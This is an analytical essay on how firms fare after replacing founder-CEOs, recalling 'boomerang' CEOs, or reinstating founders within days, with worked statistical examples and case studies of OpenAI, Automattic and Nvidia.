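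Resignations can also harm a company. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, studied young British companies whose senior managers gained better opportunities elsewhere because of a policy supporting businesses in particular areas. Their departures significantly damaged the companies they left. Like a death, this kind of resignation comes at a time the company didn't choose and can remove a manager it wanted to keep.

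### Planned replacements and sudden losses

A planned replacement can help a company even though the sudden loss of a founder does harm, because the board can keep a founder who suits the job and can wait to replace one who doesn't until it has found a better candidate. When founders die, companies lose those who suit the job as well as those who don't.

Chen and Thompson's model shows how a single mechanism can produce both results. Profit depends on the quality of the business, q, and the ability of its manager, a. In their main simulation, output is √(q × a), and the manager costs a, because more able people can earn more elsewhere. A strong business suffers under a weak manager, while a very able manager costs more than a middling business can justify. The most profitable manager for a business of quality q has ability q/4. Changing managers also has a transition cost, c, which covers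 disruption and the expense of supervising an outsider. Replacing the founder is worthwhile if

(½√q − √a)² > c

The left-hand side measures how badly the founder and the business are matched. Chen and Thompson set c at 0.35, which made about 12% of the simulated companies replace their founder, close to the rate in their Danish data.

A founder of ability 1 is a perfect match for a business of quality 4 (the qualities are invented), and profit is √4 − 1 = 1. If the business improves to quality 16, profit under the founder rises to √16 − 1 = 3. The best outsider has ability 4 and would make √64 − 4 = 4, or 3.65 after the transition cost of 0.35, so replacing the founder adds 0.65. If the founder instead dies while the business still has quality 4, the transition cost reduces profit by about a third, to 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, even if the successor is equally able. A company that has to fill the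 job in a hurry may choose someone less suitable and lose more.

The model covers only two periods and leaves out uncertainty about the new manager, so, as Chen and Thompson acknowledge, it can't explain why harm lasts for ten years or why so many companies fail after a replacement. Choi and colleagues attribute the lasting harm to organizational capital, meaning the relationships, reputation and ways of working that a founding team builds up and that successors can't easily take over. Employees may also leave after the founder does. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) reports that founders' deaths significantly increase staff turnover. In a planned handover, the founder has time to introduce customers to the successor and explain how the company works.

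The kinds of company also differ. Ewens and Marx studied start-ups whose investors could recruit from a large pool of experienced executives. Many of the replacements had worked at companies such as IBM, Oracle, HP and Cisco. A small construction firm that loses its owner is unlikely to find a replacement with comparable experience.

Succession plans seem to make departures less disruptive at listed companies too. According to *Changing of the Guards*, listed companies with formal plans have fewer forced departures and fewer interim chief executives, and their investors face less uncertainty when the chief executive changes. Well-run companies may be more likely to have a plan, which could explain part of the difference.

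A sudden ouster resembles a planned replacement in that the board has chosen to act, but as with a founder's death, the board may have no successor ready and little help from the founder. Nvidia was in this position after Huang resigned. Neither Ewens and Marx nor Choi and colleagues measured such cases separately. A forecast should be closer to the results for planned replacements if the board has named an experienced successor and the founder is helping, and closer to the results for deaths if neither is true.

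### Listed companies and the recovery after a bad year

Listed companies tend to do badly before a change of chief executive and better afterwards. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002), in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, found this pattern in accounting results measured against those of other firms. The improvement was greater when the successor came from outside and when large institutions held more of the shares. Announcements of the change also brought positive abnormal stock returns on average. These findings concern chief executives in general, few of whom founded their companies. Research on forced departures alone is divided on whether operating results improve afterwards.

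Part of such a recovery would usually have come without a new chief executive, because luck contributes to a very bad year. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Kahneman and Tversky's rule of pulling a forecast towards the average gives its size, with the correlation between one year's results and the next year's as the predictability score. Suppose that profit margins in an industry average 10%, that the correlation is 0.5 and that a company's margin drops to 2%. The forecast for the following year is 10 + 0.5 × (2 − 10) = 6%, even if nothing changes. (These figures are invented.)

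Now suppose that the board dismisses the chief executive after the bad year, and the margin under the successor is 7%. This is 5 points higher than in the bad year but still 3 points below the industry average. The best estimate of the successor's contribution is 1 point, the difference between 7% and the expected margin of 6%. Before-and-after comparisons therefore tend to overstate the benefit of a replacement that follows a bad year, while comparisons with the average company tend to understate it.

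The best way to judge the effect of replacing a chief executive is to compare companies that did so after a bad year with companies that had an equally bad year and didn't. A comparison with the whole industry isn't enough, because most companies in it had no bad luck to recover from. Even the better comparison can mislead if boards kept a chief executive because they knew the trouble was temporary.

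Later luck doesn't affect how a stock price reacts to an announcement, but the reaction combines several kinds of news. Investors learn that the chief executive is leaving, perhaps who will take over, and sometimes that the company's problems are worse than they had thought. A small fall after a dismissal could mean that investors welcome the change but dislike what it reveals about the company.

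A sudden death gives better evidence of an executive's value than a dismissal does, because the board didn't decide on it in response to bad results. *What death can tell* uses the share-price reaction to measure how much more value investors expected the executive to add than the likely successor, after allowing for each one's pay and for the disruption. A reaction near zero can therefore mean that the executive was excellent and investors expected an equally good successor.

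On average, a chief executive's death reduces a company's value only slightly, according to ECGI's *In Conversation with Prof. Dirk Jenter*. Individual deaths can cause large changes in either direction. A 2016 version of *Good and Bad CEOs*, by Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, found that sudden deaths usually caused large losses, especially when the chief executive was young and new to the job. Sudden deaths of old, long-serving chief executives brought large gains on average, as did deaths that investors could see coming. The paper's 2023 version reports that the price reactions predict changes in operating performance, so investors do seem to know something about which chief executives help.

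Quartz's *What really happens to stocks when a CEO dies* describes 1985 research on 53 senior executives who died suddenly between 1971 and 1982. Some of their companies' share prices rose after the deaths. One explanation is that some of these executives were entrenched, meaning the board would have found it hard to remove them. A founder with many votes or loyal directors could be entrenched too. *Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs* reports that investors' reactions to unexpected deaths grew steadily larger between 1950 and 2009, so figures from the earlier decades may understate how much investors would react now.

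Age and length of service are still weak guides to any one founder. Nvidia's shares jumped when Huang came back, even though he had led the company for more than 30 years, which would place him among the chief executives whose deaths tend to raise the share price. Jenter and colleagues found that the characteristics of the chief executive and the company left much of the variation unexplained.

Some evidence suggests that listed companies do better while a founder is still in charge. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) studied 2,327 large US companies between 1992 and 2002, of which 361 had a founder-CEO for at least part of the period. An investor who put equal amounts into each founder-led company would have earned an abnormal return of 8.3% a year. After controls for company and CEO characteristics, the abnormal return was 4.4% a year.

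Subtracting 4.4% a year from the forecast for a company that loses its founder would be a mistake. Founders may stay on because they expect good results, as Fahlenbrach notes, and companies that do badly may already have replaced theirs. Fahlenbrach used instrumental variables to allow for this when analysing company valuations and investment, but not when analysing share returns. Fahlenbrach also cites an earlier study of 47 founder-led companies between 1980 and 1991, which found no overall effect on returns. Even if founders do cause higher returns, the companies in this sample mostly kept a founder who suited them, while a board considering an ouster may have good reason to think its founder is unsuitable.

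### Base rates by company type

Only the Danish survival rates in the table are strictly base rates. The other figures are differences between groups, which a forecaster should use to adjust a starting estimate based on the company's size, industry and recent results. If that estimate already accounts for poor results, adding the full raw difference would count them twice.

| Type of company | Sample | What followed | Main weakness |
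|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed US start-ups that replaced a founder | Ewens and Marx: 8,879 start-ups | IPO or attractive acquisition 6 points less likely in the raw comparison, 42 points more likely in the instrumented one | Very wide margin of error; non-compete law may affect success in other ways |
| Investor-backed US start-ups that replaced any CEO | Conti and Graham: 3,695 start-ups | Better financial results and more innovation, especially under experienced outsiders | Matching can't remove differences that researchers didn't observe |
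| Danish start-ups whose sole founder handed over management | Chen and Thompson: 2,349 start-ups | 35% survived to 2004, or 53% of those still going in 2002, against 74% where the founder stayed; survivors' sales 55% higher | Some companies may already have been failing; a sale counts as not surviving |
| US start-ups that lost a founding team member to death | Choi and colleagues: about 25,000 start-ups and their twins | Revenue 35% lower; closure within a year 12 points more likely | Covers early employees as well as founders, and no board chose the departure |
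| Listed companies that changed CEO | Huson and colleagues: listed firms | Accounting results fell beforehand and improved afterwards | Part of the recovery may be regression to the mean; few founders |
| Listed companies whose CEO died | Jenter and colleagues: deaths of serving CEOs | Losses after most sudden deaths; gains on average after those of old, long-serving CEOs | Prices show what investors expected, compared with the likely successor |
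| Large US listed companies with a founder in charge | Fahlenbrach: 361 founder-led companies out of 2,327 | Abnormal return of 4.4% a year after controls | Founders may stay because they expect success; doesn't measure the effect of removing one |

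## Founders who return after years away

Shareholders of large US companies have, on average, earned less under returning chief executives than under first-time ones, and less under returning founders than under others who returned. How much the returning chief executive is to blame is much less clear, because boards usually recall someone when the company is already in trouble.

The main evidence comes from *Boomerang CEOs*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review in which Bingham, Hendricks, Howell and Kolev compared 167 boomerang CEOs with more than 6,000 other chief executives. The boomerang CEOs ran companies in the S&P Composite 1500, a broad index of US shares, between 1992 and 2017. Annual stock performance was 10.1% lower under them. Derousseau (2020), in *OK Boomerang*, adds that the returns include dividends and that the companies also lagged their industries. Derousseau describes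 the gap as the amount by which the shares trailed each year, so it is in percentage points. If the other companies returned 12% a year, these returned about 2%.

The gap was wider in fast-changing industries and for founders, who made up 4% of all the chief executives but 44% of the boomerangs. Neither the published article nor the summary by Howell (2019), in *Boomerang CEOs*, puts a number on the founder difference, gives a margin of error or lists the control variables. The size of the sample still allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Suppose that annual returns have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points from one tenure to another (an assumed figure). The 95% margin of error for 167 boomerang CEOs is then

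1.96 × 30 / √167 ≈ 4.6 points

which would put the gap between about 5 and 15 points a year. The comparison of founders with other returners is shakier, since it sets about 73 people against 94:

1.96 × 30 × √(1/73 + 1/94) ≈ 9 points

On this assumption, returning founders would have to trail other returning CEOs by about 9 points a year before the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Howell calls the negative effect "especially strong" for founders, so a forecaster can expect them to do somewhat worse but has no good basis for saying how much worse.

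The counts of founders and returners are also uncertain. Bingham and colleagues included people who went from CEO to co-CEO and back, who had never really left. Dal Cortivo (2022), in *The impact of CEO reappointments on firm innovation*, searched similar data for 1992 to 2021 and found 126 apparent reappointments, but could confirm only 73 from company filings and other records. The 4% figure for founders looks too low. It implies about 257 founders among 6,429 chief executives, yet Fahlenbrach found 361 founder-led companies in a sample of large US companies that ended in 2002. If Bingham and colleagues missed founders mainly among the ordinary chief executives, founders are still more common among returners, but by less than the elevenfold difference between 44% and 4%.

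### What a ten-point gap adds up to

Second tenures tend to be short. *Why boomerang CEOs aren't the worst option, according to new data* (MacLellan, 2023) reports figures from Insightia, a governance data firm, for the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the US stock market. Returning CEOs in the index stayed for about a year and a half, compared with an average of seven years for all CEOs in the index.

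If shares elsewhere return r a year and the boomerang company trails by g, its shareholders end up behind by

shortfall = 1 − ((1 + r − g) / (1 + r))^years

With r at 12% and g at 10.1 points, an investment of $10,000 grows as follows.

| Years | Other companies | Boomerang company | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $11,850 | $10,290 | 13% |
| 3 | $14,050 | $10,580 | 25% |
| 7 | $22,110 | $11,410 | 48% |

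The top row is closest to a typical second tenure, although a year and a half is probably an underestimate. Many of Insightia's boomerang CEOs were still in office in April 2023, so their tenures were either cut short in the data or left out of the average. The bottom row would be a poor forecast for a founder who lasts seven years, because boards tend to remove chief executives whose companies do badly, so those who last that long have usually done better than average.

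Short tenures can also exaggerate an annual figure. A share that falls 30% over a six-month tenure has an annualised return of −51%. If Bingham and colleagues gave every tenure equal weight, a few brief failures could account for much of the ten points.

### Companies that were already in trouble

Boards seldom recall a former chief executive while the company is doing well. In *The Market for Comeback CEOs* (2007), Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan found that a recall is more likely when the current chief executive has done badly and the former one did well and still has strong ties to the company. In *Former CEO Directors* (2010), the same researchers report that former chief executives often return after extremely poor results under their successors. MacLellan concludes from Insightia's data that boomerang CEOs "start at a disadvantage" and don't cause the slump.

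That argument is stronger for profits than for share prices. Profits may stay low for years after a crisis, whoever is in charge. But the share price has usually fallen before the founder comes back, so a crisis lowers later stock returns only if it turns out worse than investors expected.

The return itself can bring bad news of this kind. Shares in the retailer J.C. Penney jumped on news that Ron Johnson had lost the top job, then tumbled when investors learned that his predecessor, Mike Ullman, was coming back. Bingham and colleagues took Ullman's return as a sign that the company had nobody else to turn to. Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan also found that investors react negatively, on average, when a company announces that it is recalling a former chief executive. If the ten-point gap includes the fall on announcement day, the returning chief executive's decisions don't account for all of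 it.

Bingham and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing boomerang CEOs with other chief executives hired in a crisis. The gap persisted, so the poor results of companies that change leaders in hard times can't fully explain it. But they don't define a crisis in their article or report whether the two groups faced equally serious ones. Outside candidates often see confidential figures before they accept a job, and the best of them may turn down the companies in the deepest trouble. A founder might accept anyway, out of loyalty or to protect a large shareholding.

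An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that companies in a recoverable crisis go on to return 8% a year and companies in a severe one −8%, whoever runs them, and that investors can't yet tell which is which. Three-quarters of the companies that hire someone new have a recoverable crisis, but only a quarter of those that recall a former chief executive do. The average returns are

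- new chief executive: 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−8) = 4%
- former chief executive: 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × (−8) = −4%

Returning founders trail by 8 points even though the choice of leader made no difference to any company. To remove this gap, researchers would need to match companies on how serious their crises were, not just on whether they were in crisis. Ideally, they would also match on whether other candidates had refused the job, but few boards disclose this.

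Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan compared companies that recalled a chief executive with a control sample and found no difference in accounting or stock market performance over the next two years. They concluded that these boards had hired the best candidate available in the circumstances. Their result may be compatible with a ten-point gap, because they followed companies for two years rather than the whole tenure, their data ended about a decade earlier, and recalls are rare enough that a study could easily miss a gap of several points.

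Dal Cortivo offers another explanation for the difference between the two results. Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan studied former chief executives who had stayed on the board, while Bingham and colleagues studied people who had left the company. A former chief executive on the board keeps up with the business, so it would make sense for them to do better. But the co-CEOs in Bingham and colleagues' sample hadn't left, so this distinction doesn't fully separate the two samples.

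The effect of a return is easier to study when the company doesn't fully control its timing. UWM's *Second Chances in the C-Suite* (2026) describes research by Hyunji Lee, a doctoral student, on South Korean executives who stepped down after legal sanctions and became free to return when the president pardoned them. Operating performance, investment and growth often improved at their companies, although the stock market reacted cautiously. Presidents may prefer to pardon executives whose companies are about to invest, so the returns may not have caused the improvement. Many of these executives also won't have been founders or even chief executives. Still, the research shows that a company's results can improve even when investors react weakly to the return.

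A sensible starting forecast for shareholder returns is about five percentage points a year below similar companies, halfway between the two main studies. The estimate of the returning founder's own effect should be closer to zero, because the crisis comparison leaves out so much. The expected gap should also be smaller if the company is known to be healthy or the founder was chosen over strong outside candidates.

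### Counts of gains and losses

Insightia counted 35 chief executives whom Russell 3000 companies had reappointed since 2018. Shareholders had a positive return after 16 of them arrived and a decline after the other 19. At first this looks more favourable than the research that found weak results under returning chief executives, and MacLellan reads it as a challenge to that research.

The count doesn't support that conclusion. With only 35 cases, the true rate of gains could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 62%. The count also isn't adjusted for market movements. Nineteen chief executives returned in 2022, compared with 13 in the previous four years, and share prices generally fell in 2022, so some of the losses would have happened under any chief executive.

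A ten-point gap would in any case barely show up in a count like this one. Suppose that shares return 12% a year on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 35%. About 57% of them would then rise over 18 months, or about 44% if the average return were ten points lower. Among 35 companies, that means about 15 expected gains with the gap and 20 without it, and Insightia found 16. On these assumptions, its result is about two and a half times as likely if the gap exists as if it doesn't. The weak market of 2022 reduces that ratio, perhaps to nearly one, so the count should hardly change a forecast. With a five-point gap, the shares have about an even chance of rising over 18 months.

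Six companies that recalled a chief executive, among them Disney, Starbucks, DuPont and Dollar General, lost a total of $88 billion in market value in the six months before the announcements, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. Six months after the announcements, they had recovered only $10 billion of it. This fits the view that boards recall people in a crisis. It is little evidence of how well the returning executives did, because a share price that has fallen for good reasons may not recover even under a better leader.

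More recent counts appeared in November 2026, when Huang's departure and reinstatement at Nvidia revived interest in returning founders. CFi.CN's *黄仁勋重掌英伟达 创始人回归常成股价催化剂* (2026) lists share-price changes after six well-known returns, over three years where that much time has passed. Four of the six stocks beat the S&P 500.

| Chief executive | Company and year of return | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
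| Steve Jobs | Apple, 1997 | +414% |
| Charles Schwab | Charles Schwab, 2004 | +141% |
| Larry Page | Google, 2011 | +84% |
| Howard Schultz | Starbucks, 2008 | +78% |
| Bob Iger | Disney, 2022 | +14% |
| Kevin Plank | Under Armour, 2024 | −40% so far |

Four successes in six returns, or 67%, is a poor base rate for the next founder who comes back. It is much better than the record Bingham and colleagues found, but people remember returns partly because they went well. The list leaves out Paul Allaire's return at Xerox, where the shares fell 60% before he left in 2001, and it includes Iger, who didn't found Disney.

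### When one return dwarfs the rest

The six changes in the table have a mean of 115% and a median (the midpoint of the middle two) of 81%. Without Jobs's return to Apple, the mean falls to 55%, but the median falls only to 78%. One exceptional result can move the mean a long way because its full size is included in the calculation. The median depends on the order of the cases, so it would still be 81% if Apple had gained 4,000%.

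The gap between mean and median returns widens over long periods. A share can lose at most 100% of its value, but its gains compound and have no upper limit. If each company's shares have an even chance every year of rising 50% or falling 30%, the average yearly change is +10%, so after ten years the mean holding is worth 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times the original investment. The median company has had five good years and five bad ones, and its shares are worth only (1.5 × 0.7)^5 ≈ 1.3 times as much as at the start. Only about 38% of the companies reach the mean. A few will appear to have exceptional chief executives, even though none has a better one than the others.

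*Second Time Is A Charm?* (2015) compares share-price gains, measured against the S&P 500, under twelve second-term chief executives with those under the people they replaced. The second-term group came out ahead by 10,642 percentage points, nearly all of it because of Jobs. Only six of the twelve improved on their predecessors, so the median difference must be close to zero. That is far more useful for forecasting how the next returner will do than the 10,642-point lead. Even a returner who beats a predecessor can lag the market, as several of the twelve still trailed the index and only slowed the decline.

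The choice of end date matters almost as much. Phillips (2026), in *Steve Jobs Went Back to Apple in 1997*, calculates that $10,000 put into Apple shares when Jobs returned had grown to $18.6 million. By CFi.CN's figure, the same investment was worth about $51,000 after three years. The larger sum includes some fifteen years of growth after Jobs stepped down as CEO in 2011.

The skew affects Bingham and colleagues' average much less, because they used annual returns and had 167 cases. Apple's 414% over three years is about 73% a year, and one company with that return would raise the group's average by less than half a percentage point. The mean is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy shares in many companies with returning founders, since the gain from one Apple could offset the losses from many failures. For forecasting how a single company will do, or whether it will beat the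 market, the median and the share of past cases that beat the market are better starting points.

### Why second tenures might go badly

Boards have good reasons to recall former chief executives, who already know the business, need less time to learn the job and may reassure staff and investors. Bingham and colleagues suggest four reasons why these advantages often aren't enough: outdated knowledge, fixed ideas, a lack of the right skills, and poor succession planning that left the board with few alternatives. Their data support some of these explanations more than others.

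If outdated knowledge is the problem, returners should do worst where business conditions change fastest, and they did. They should also do worse the longer they have been away, but the published article gives no result for this more direct test. Insightia puts the average absence at only two years and four months. A technology company can change a great deal in that time, but many other businesses change much less. DuPont reappointed Edward Breen as CEO about eight months after he handed over the job, and he was its chairman in between. Another possible explanation for the industry result is that technology companies that have fallen behind their rivals are harder to rescue, whoever is in charge.

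Some returning CEOs understand that conditions have changed but still trust the strategy that worked the first time. Bingham and colleagues point to Michael Dell, who in their view kept doing the same thing at Dell after it had stopped working. Hamori et al. (2015) provide better evidence from a study of new chief executives who had already been CEO of another company. Those who moved straight from one top job to the next, or who had run an organization of similar size or in a related industry, performed significantly worse than those with no such experience. A boomerang CEO's earlier job is even more similar because it was at the same company. But many boomerang CEOs at least know why the company's old strategy worked, which an outsider doesn't.

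Derousseau writes that leaders who innovate aggressively after returning seem more likely to succeed, citing Ron Shaich at the restaurant chain Panera Bread and Schultz at Starbucks. This is weak evidence, because people tend to call a big change bold when it works and reckless when it fails. Dal Cortivo looked at patents and found no clear sign that recalled chief executives made companies more innovative. Of four measures, only patent citations differed significantly, and they were lower. With just 19 reappointments, the analysis can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

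The argument about skills applies mainly to founders. Kolev told NPR (2023) that founders usually have the skills to run a new venture but often lack the administrative skills for a larger, more complex firm. That would explain why founders did worse than other returners. It fits less well with Fahlenbrach's results for companies still run by a founder, unless many of those who left and came back had already struggled to manage a big company. Comparing returning founders with founders who never left would help separate a lack of skill from the effects of having been away.

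Control rights may instead explain the founders' results. A founder with many votes or friends on the board can get the job back without being the best candidate. Semafor's *Boomerang CEOs are corporate security blankets* (2025) remarks that returning chief executives are sometimes "elbowing their way" in. A former chief executive who owns few shares has to persuade the directors, which should screen out some weaker candidates. If control explains the difference, returning founders who had to win over an independent board should do about as well as other returners. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a forecaster can check who controlled the board when the founder came back.

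Another possible explanation is poor succession planning. On this view, the return is a symptom of a badly run company, which might do just as badly under someone else. Insightia's figures partly fit this explanation. It rated 12 of the 22 Russell 3000 companies then led by a boomerang CEO as highly vulnerable to activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes. But that rating could equally reflect the crisis that led to the recall. Constantine Alexandrakis, who runs the executive search firm Russell Reynolds, told Semafor that a recall doesn't necessarily mean the board bungled the succession, only that no one inside the company was both ready and a better choice.

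The board's search can help forecast how a founder's second tenure will go. It is a better sign if the directors considered several credible candidates and still chose the founder than if they dismissed a successor and called the founder the same week. Senior executives who had hoped for the top job may also leave when a former chief executive takes it, as Fortune (2025) notes, and the board could then have even fewer candidates when the founder leaves again.

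## Founders reinstated within days

Since 2023, at least three technology companies have removed a founder-CEO and reinstated him within two weeks: OpenAI, Automattic and Nvidia. The directors of OpenAI and Nvidia reversed course when people outside the boardroom could seriously harm the company and only an interim chief executive was in place. The pressure at Automattic is less clear because the company explained neither the removal nor the return.

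### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another co-founder, as chair, and he resigned the same day. Three senior researchers resigned that night. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

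Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday evening the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI employees threatened in an open letter to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier.

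The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted for the removal, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman got his job back but not his board seat, and he accepted an outside investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigators concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

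### Automattic, September 2026

Automattic owns the publishing service WordPress.com. On 9 September 2026 its board put Matt Mullenweg, the founder, chair and chief executive, on paid leave and made the chief financial officer, Mark Davies, interim chief executive. Mullenweg told staff that he had voted against the decision and that Davies had conspired with the board, according to *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days* (Dina, 2026). A company spokesperson said Davies had the board's full confidence.

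By late Thursday Mullenweg was telling employees that he was back "in control" and that the directors agreed with him again (Slashdot, *Automattic's Matt Mullenweg Claims He's Back 'In Control'*, 2026). On Saturday a spokesperson confirmed that he was chair and chief executive and now had the board's full support. Mullenweg called the effort to oust him the fifth coup attempt against him. On 28 September he named a new board (Dina, *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg*, 2026).

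Mullenweg was on paid leave rather than dismissed, and he kept his board seat throughout. The case still resembles a rapid reinstatement because someone else held his job and the board had publicly backed that person. A forecaster who counts only formal dismissals would exclude it.

### Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation on Thursday 12 November 2026, after reports of several affairs, including one with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. His allies began lobbying for his reinstatement within hours. They included a Goldman Sachs executive, several technology investors and Travis Kalanick, the Uber founder who lost his own job in 2017, according to *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026).

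The board at first turned down Huang's offer to return, although three directors still supported him (Dina, 2026, *‘We’ve got this’*). On 17 November Harvey Jones, the chair, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Jones refused to take further questions about Huang (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*). By then the board had hired Heidrick & Struggles, an executive search firm, to find a permanent successor.

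On Friday 20 November the shares fell 14%. President Trump, just back from China, asked Vice President JD Vance to handle the matter, and Vance spoke privately to Huang that weekend. By Stanciuc's account, Vance tried to get the directors an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a national security threat and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, took no part in the talks.

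On Monday 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as chief executive, president and director. Nvidia said the directors were now satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, were confident he posed no security risk. Jones stayed as chair, Kress went back to being only chief financial officer, and the independent directors' investigation of Huang continued.

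### What makes a board give way

A board that has removed a founder can hold firm or take the founder back. Taking the founder back has a cost, R. The original problem remains, and the directors lose authority and perhaps their seats. Holding firm risks a loss, L, if the founder's supporters carry out their threats. If the directors think the chance of that is p, they should give way when

p × L > R

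As an invented example, suppose the directors estimate that mass resignations would destroy 80% of the company's value and that reinstating the founder would destroy 20%. They should reinstate the founder if they think the chance of mass resignations is above 25%. When the possible loss is this large, a threat to resign can work even if it is probably a bluff.

A permanent successor reduces L, because employees and customers have someone else to deal with, and raises R, because the board would have to dismiss that person to reinstate the founder. A convincing reason for the removal reduces p, because fewer people join the campaign. Delay therefore helps the board once it has a good candidate, so the founder's supporters need to do their damage, or make it look imminent, before the candidate signs.

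At OpenAI, the employees had the power to hurt the company, with Microsoft's help. They never had to act on their threat to leave, so it is unknown whether the company would have broken up. Some people probably signed only because their colleagues had. Many also stood to gain from a quick settlement, because they hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But Microsoft's offer removed much of the personal risk of leaving, and with nine in ten colleagues on the list, nobody had to fear going alone. The researchers who resigned on the first night are better evidence that the threat was real than any signature, because they left before Microsoft had offered them anything. If only half the signatories had left, OpenAI would still have lost about 45% of its staff.

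Murati's signature also mattered more than most. A board relies on an interim chief executive to persuade staff to stay, and Murati, OpenAI's first, had joined the campaign against the board within three days.

How much the threat mattered depended on what the directors valued. Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. But Microsoft's offer meant the staff would continue the same work at a company the nonprofit didn't control, so even directors who cared only about the mission had reason to prefer a settlement.

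Many Nvidia employees asked for Huang back, but shareholders and the government put more pressure on the board. Trump said the falling share price had made the board much easier to persuade than it would have been a week and a half earlier.

There is no sign that Automattic employees threatened to resign en masse. The company pointed to supportive posts by executives and staff, and Dina notes that Mullenweg had been reposting such messages. Mullenweg named a new board within three weeks of being put on leave, so he probably had voting power or the support of those who did. If so, the directors backed down because they could not have kept their seats, and the case is weak evidence of what employees can achieve.

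US government officials helped Huang in two ways that his other supporters couldn't. They gave the board information about the security and criminal risks, which weakened its reason for keeping him out. They also asked for his return on behalf of an administration that decides where Nvidia may sell its chips, so refusing could have hurt the company even if nobody made a threat. According to Representative Ro Khanna, quoted in *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (Lotz, 2026), Huang later told members of Congress that Vance had phoned the board to urge his return.

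The assurances may also be weaker evidence about Huang than they seem. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) quotes a New York Times account that Trump decided to help him despite the concerns of his own security agencies, though Trump said he first checked with the attorney general and the intelligence chief. In Hong's *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026), Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, called it "impossible to know" how much of the reversal was due to the government and how much to shareholders.

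OpenAI's employees built up pressure to reinstate their CEO in one working day, because almost all of them were in the company's chat channels and another employer was ready to hire them. Nvidia's reversal took eleven days. Its shares fell far less on the day of the resignation than they did afterward, and the president was abroad until late the following week. A forecaster who saw no movement at Nvidia after four days, the length of the whole OpenAI episode, would have been wrong to conclude that the campaign had failed.

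None of the three boards had a permanent successor ready. OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in three days. Automattic and Nvidia turned to their chief financial officers, who could keep the business running in the interim. Nvidia had come closest to finding a permanent replacement, as it had begun a search and had reportedly approached the chief executive of Arm.

**Whether outsiders accepted the reason.** OpenAI's directors accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving details, which left employees free to believe his side. Automattic's board gave no public reason at all. Even a serious public reason can fail if it convinces the wrong audience. At Nvidia, everyone knew about the suspected spy. That convinced many people in Washington, where lawmakers of both parties criticized the reinstatement, but not the people whose cooperation Nvidia needed most. Nolan reports that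 the investor Paul Graham wrote that everyone in technology except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake.

The terms of the three returns differed as much as the pressure did. Most of Altman's opponents lost their board seats, but he returned without one and with an investigation pending. Huang regained his seat immediately, under the same chair and with an investigation still running. Mullenweg got a new board. Directors can use an investigation to reverse themselves without admitting they were wrong, so a founder who accepts one should be easier to reinstate than one who refuses.

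### Nvidia's share price as a measure of Huang's value

Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% when trading opened on 12 November but closed 4.3% lower at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). On 23 November they closed up 31% at $164.50, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). Early reports gave the midday rise of about 34%.

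Working back from those closing prices gives $173.73 just before the resignation and about $125.50 just before the return. The table compares Nvidia with the S&P 500 over several periods, measured from close to close. The last column is the simplest kind of abnormal return, in percentage points.

| Period | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November, resignation announced | −4.3% | −0.4% | −4 |
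| 12 to 19 November | −16.0% | −5.8% | −10 |
| 12 to 20 November | −27.7% | −9.3% | −18 |
| 23 November, return announced | +31.1% | +4.7% | +26 |
| 12 to 23 November, whole episode | −5.3% | −5.0% | 0 |

The estimated loss from Huang's departure could be 4, 10 or 18 points, depending on when the measurement stops. A longer period includes investors who took a few days to work out what his departure meant, but it also includes reactions to other bad news. The 14% fall on 20 November followed reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that investors were also worried about heavy borrowing to pay for AI projects and about political scrutiny after the Democrats'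 midterm victory.

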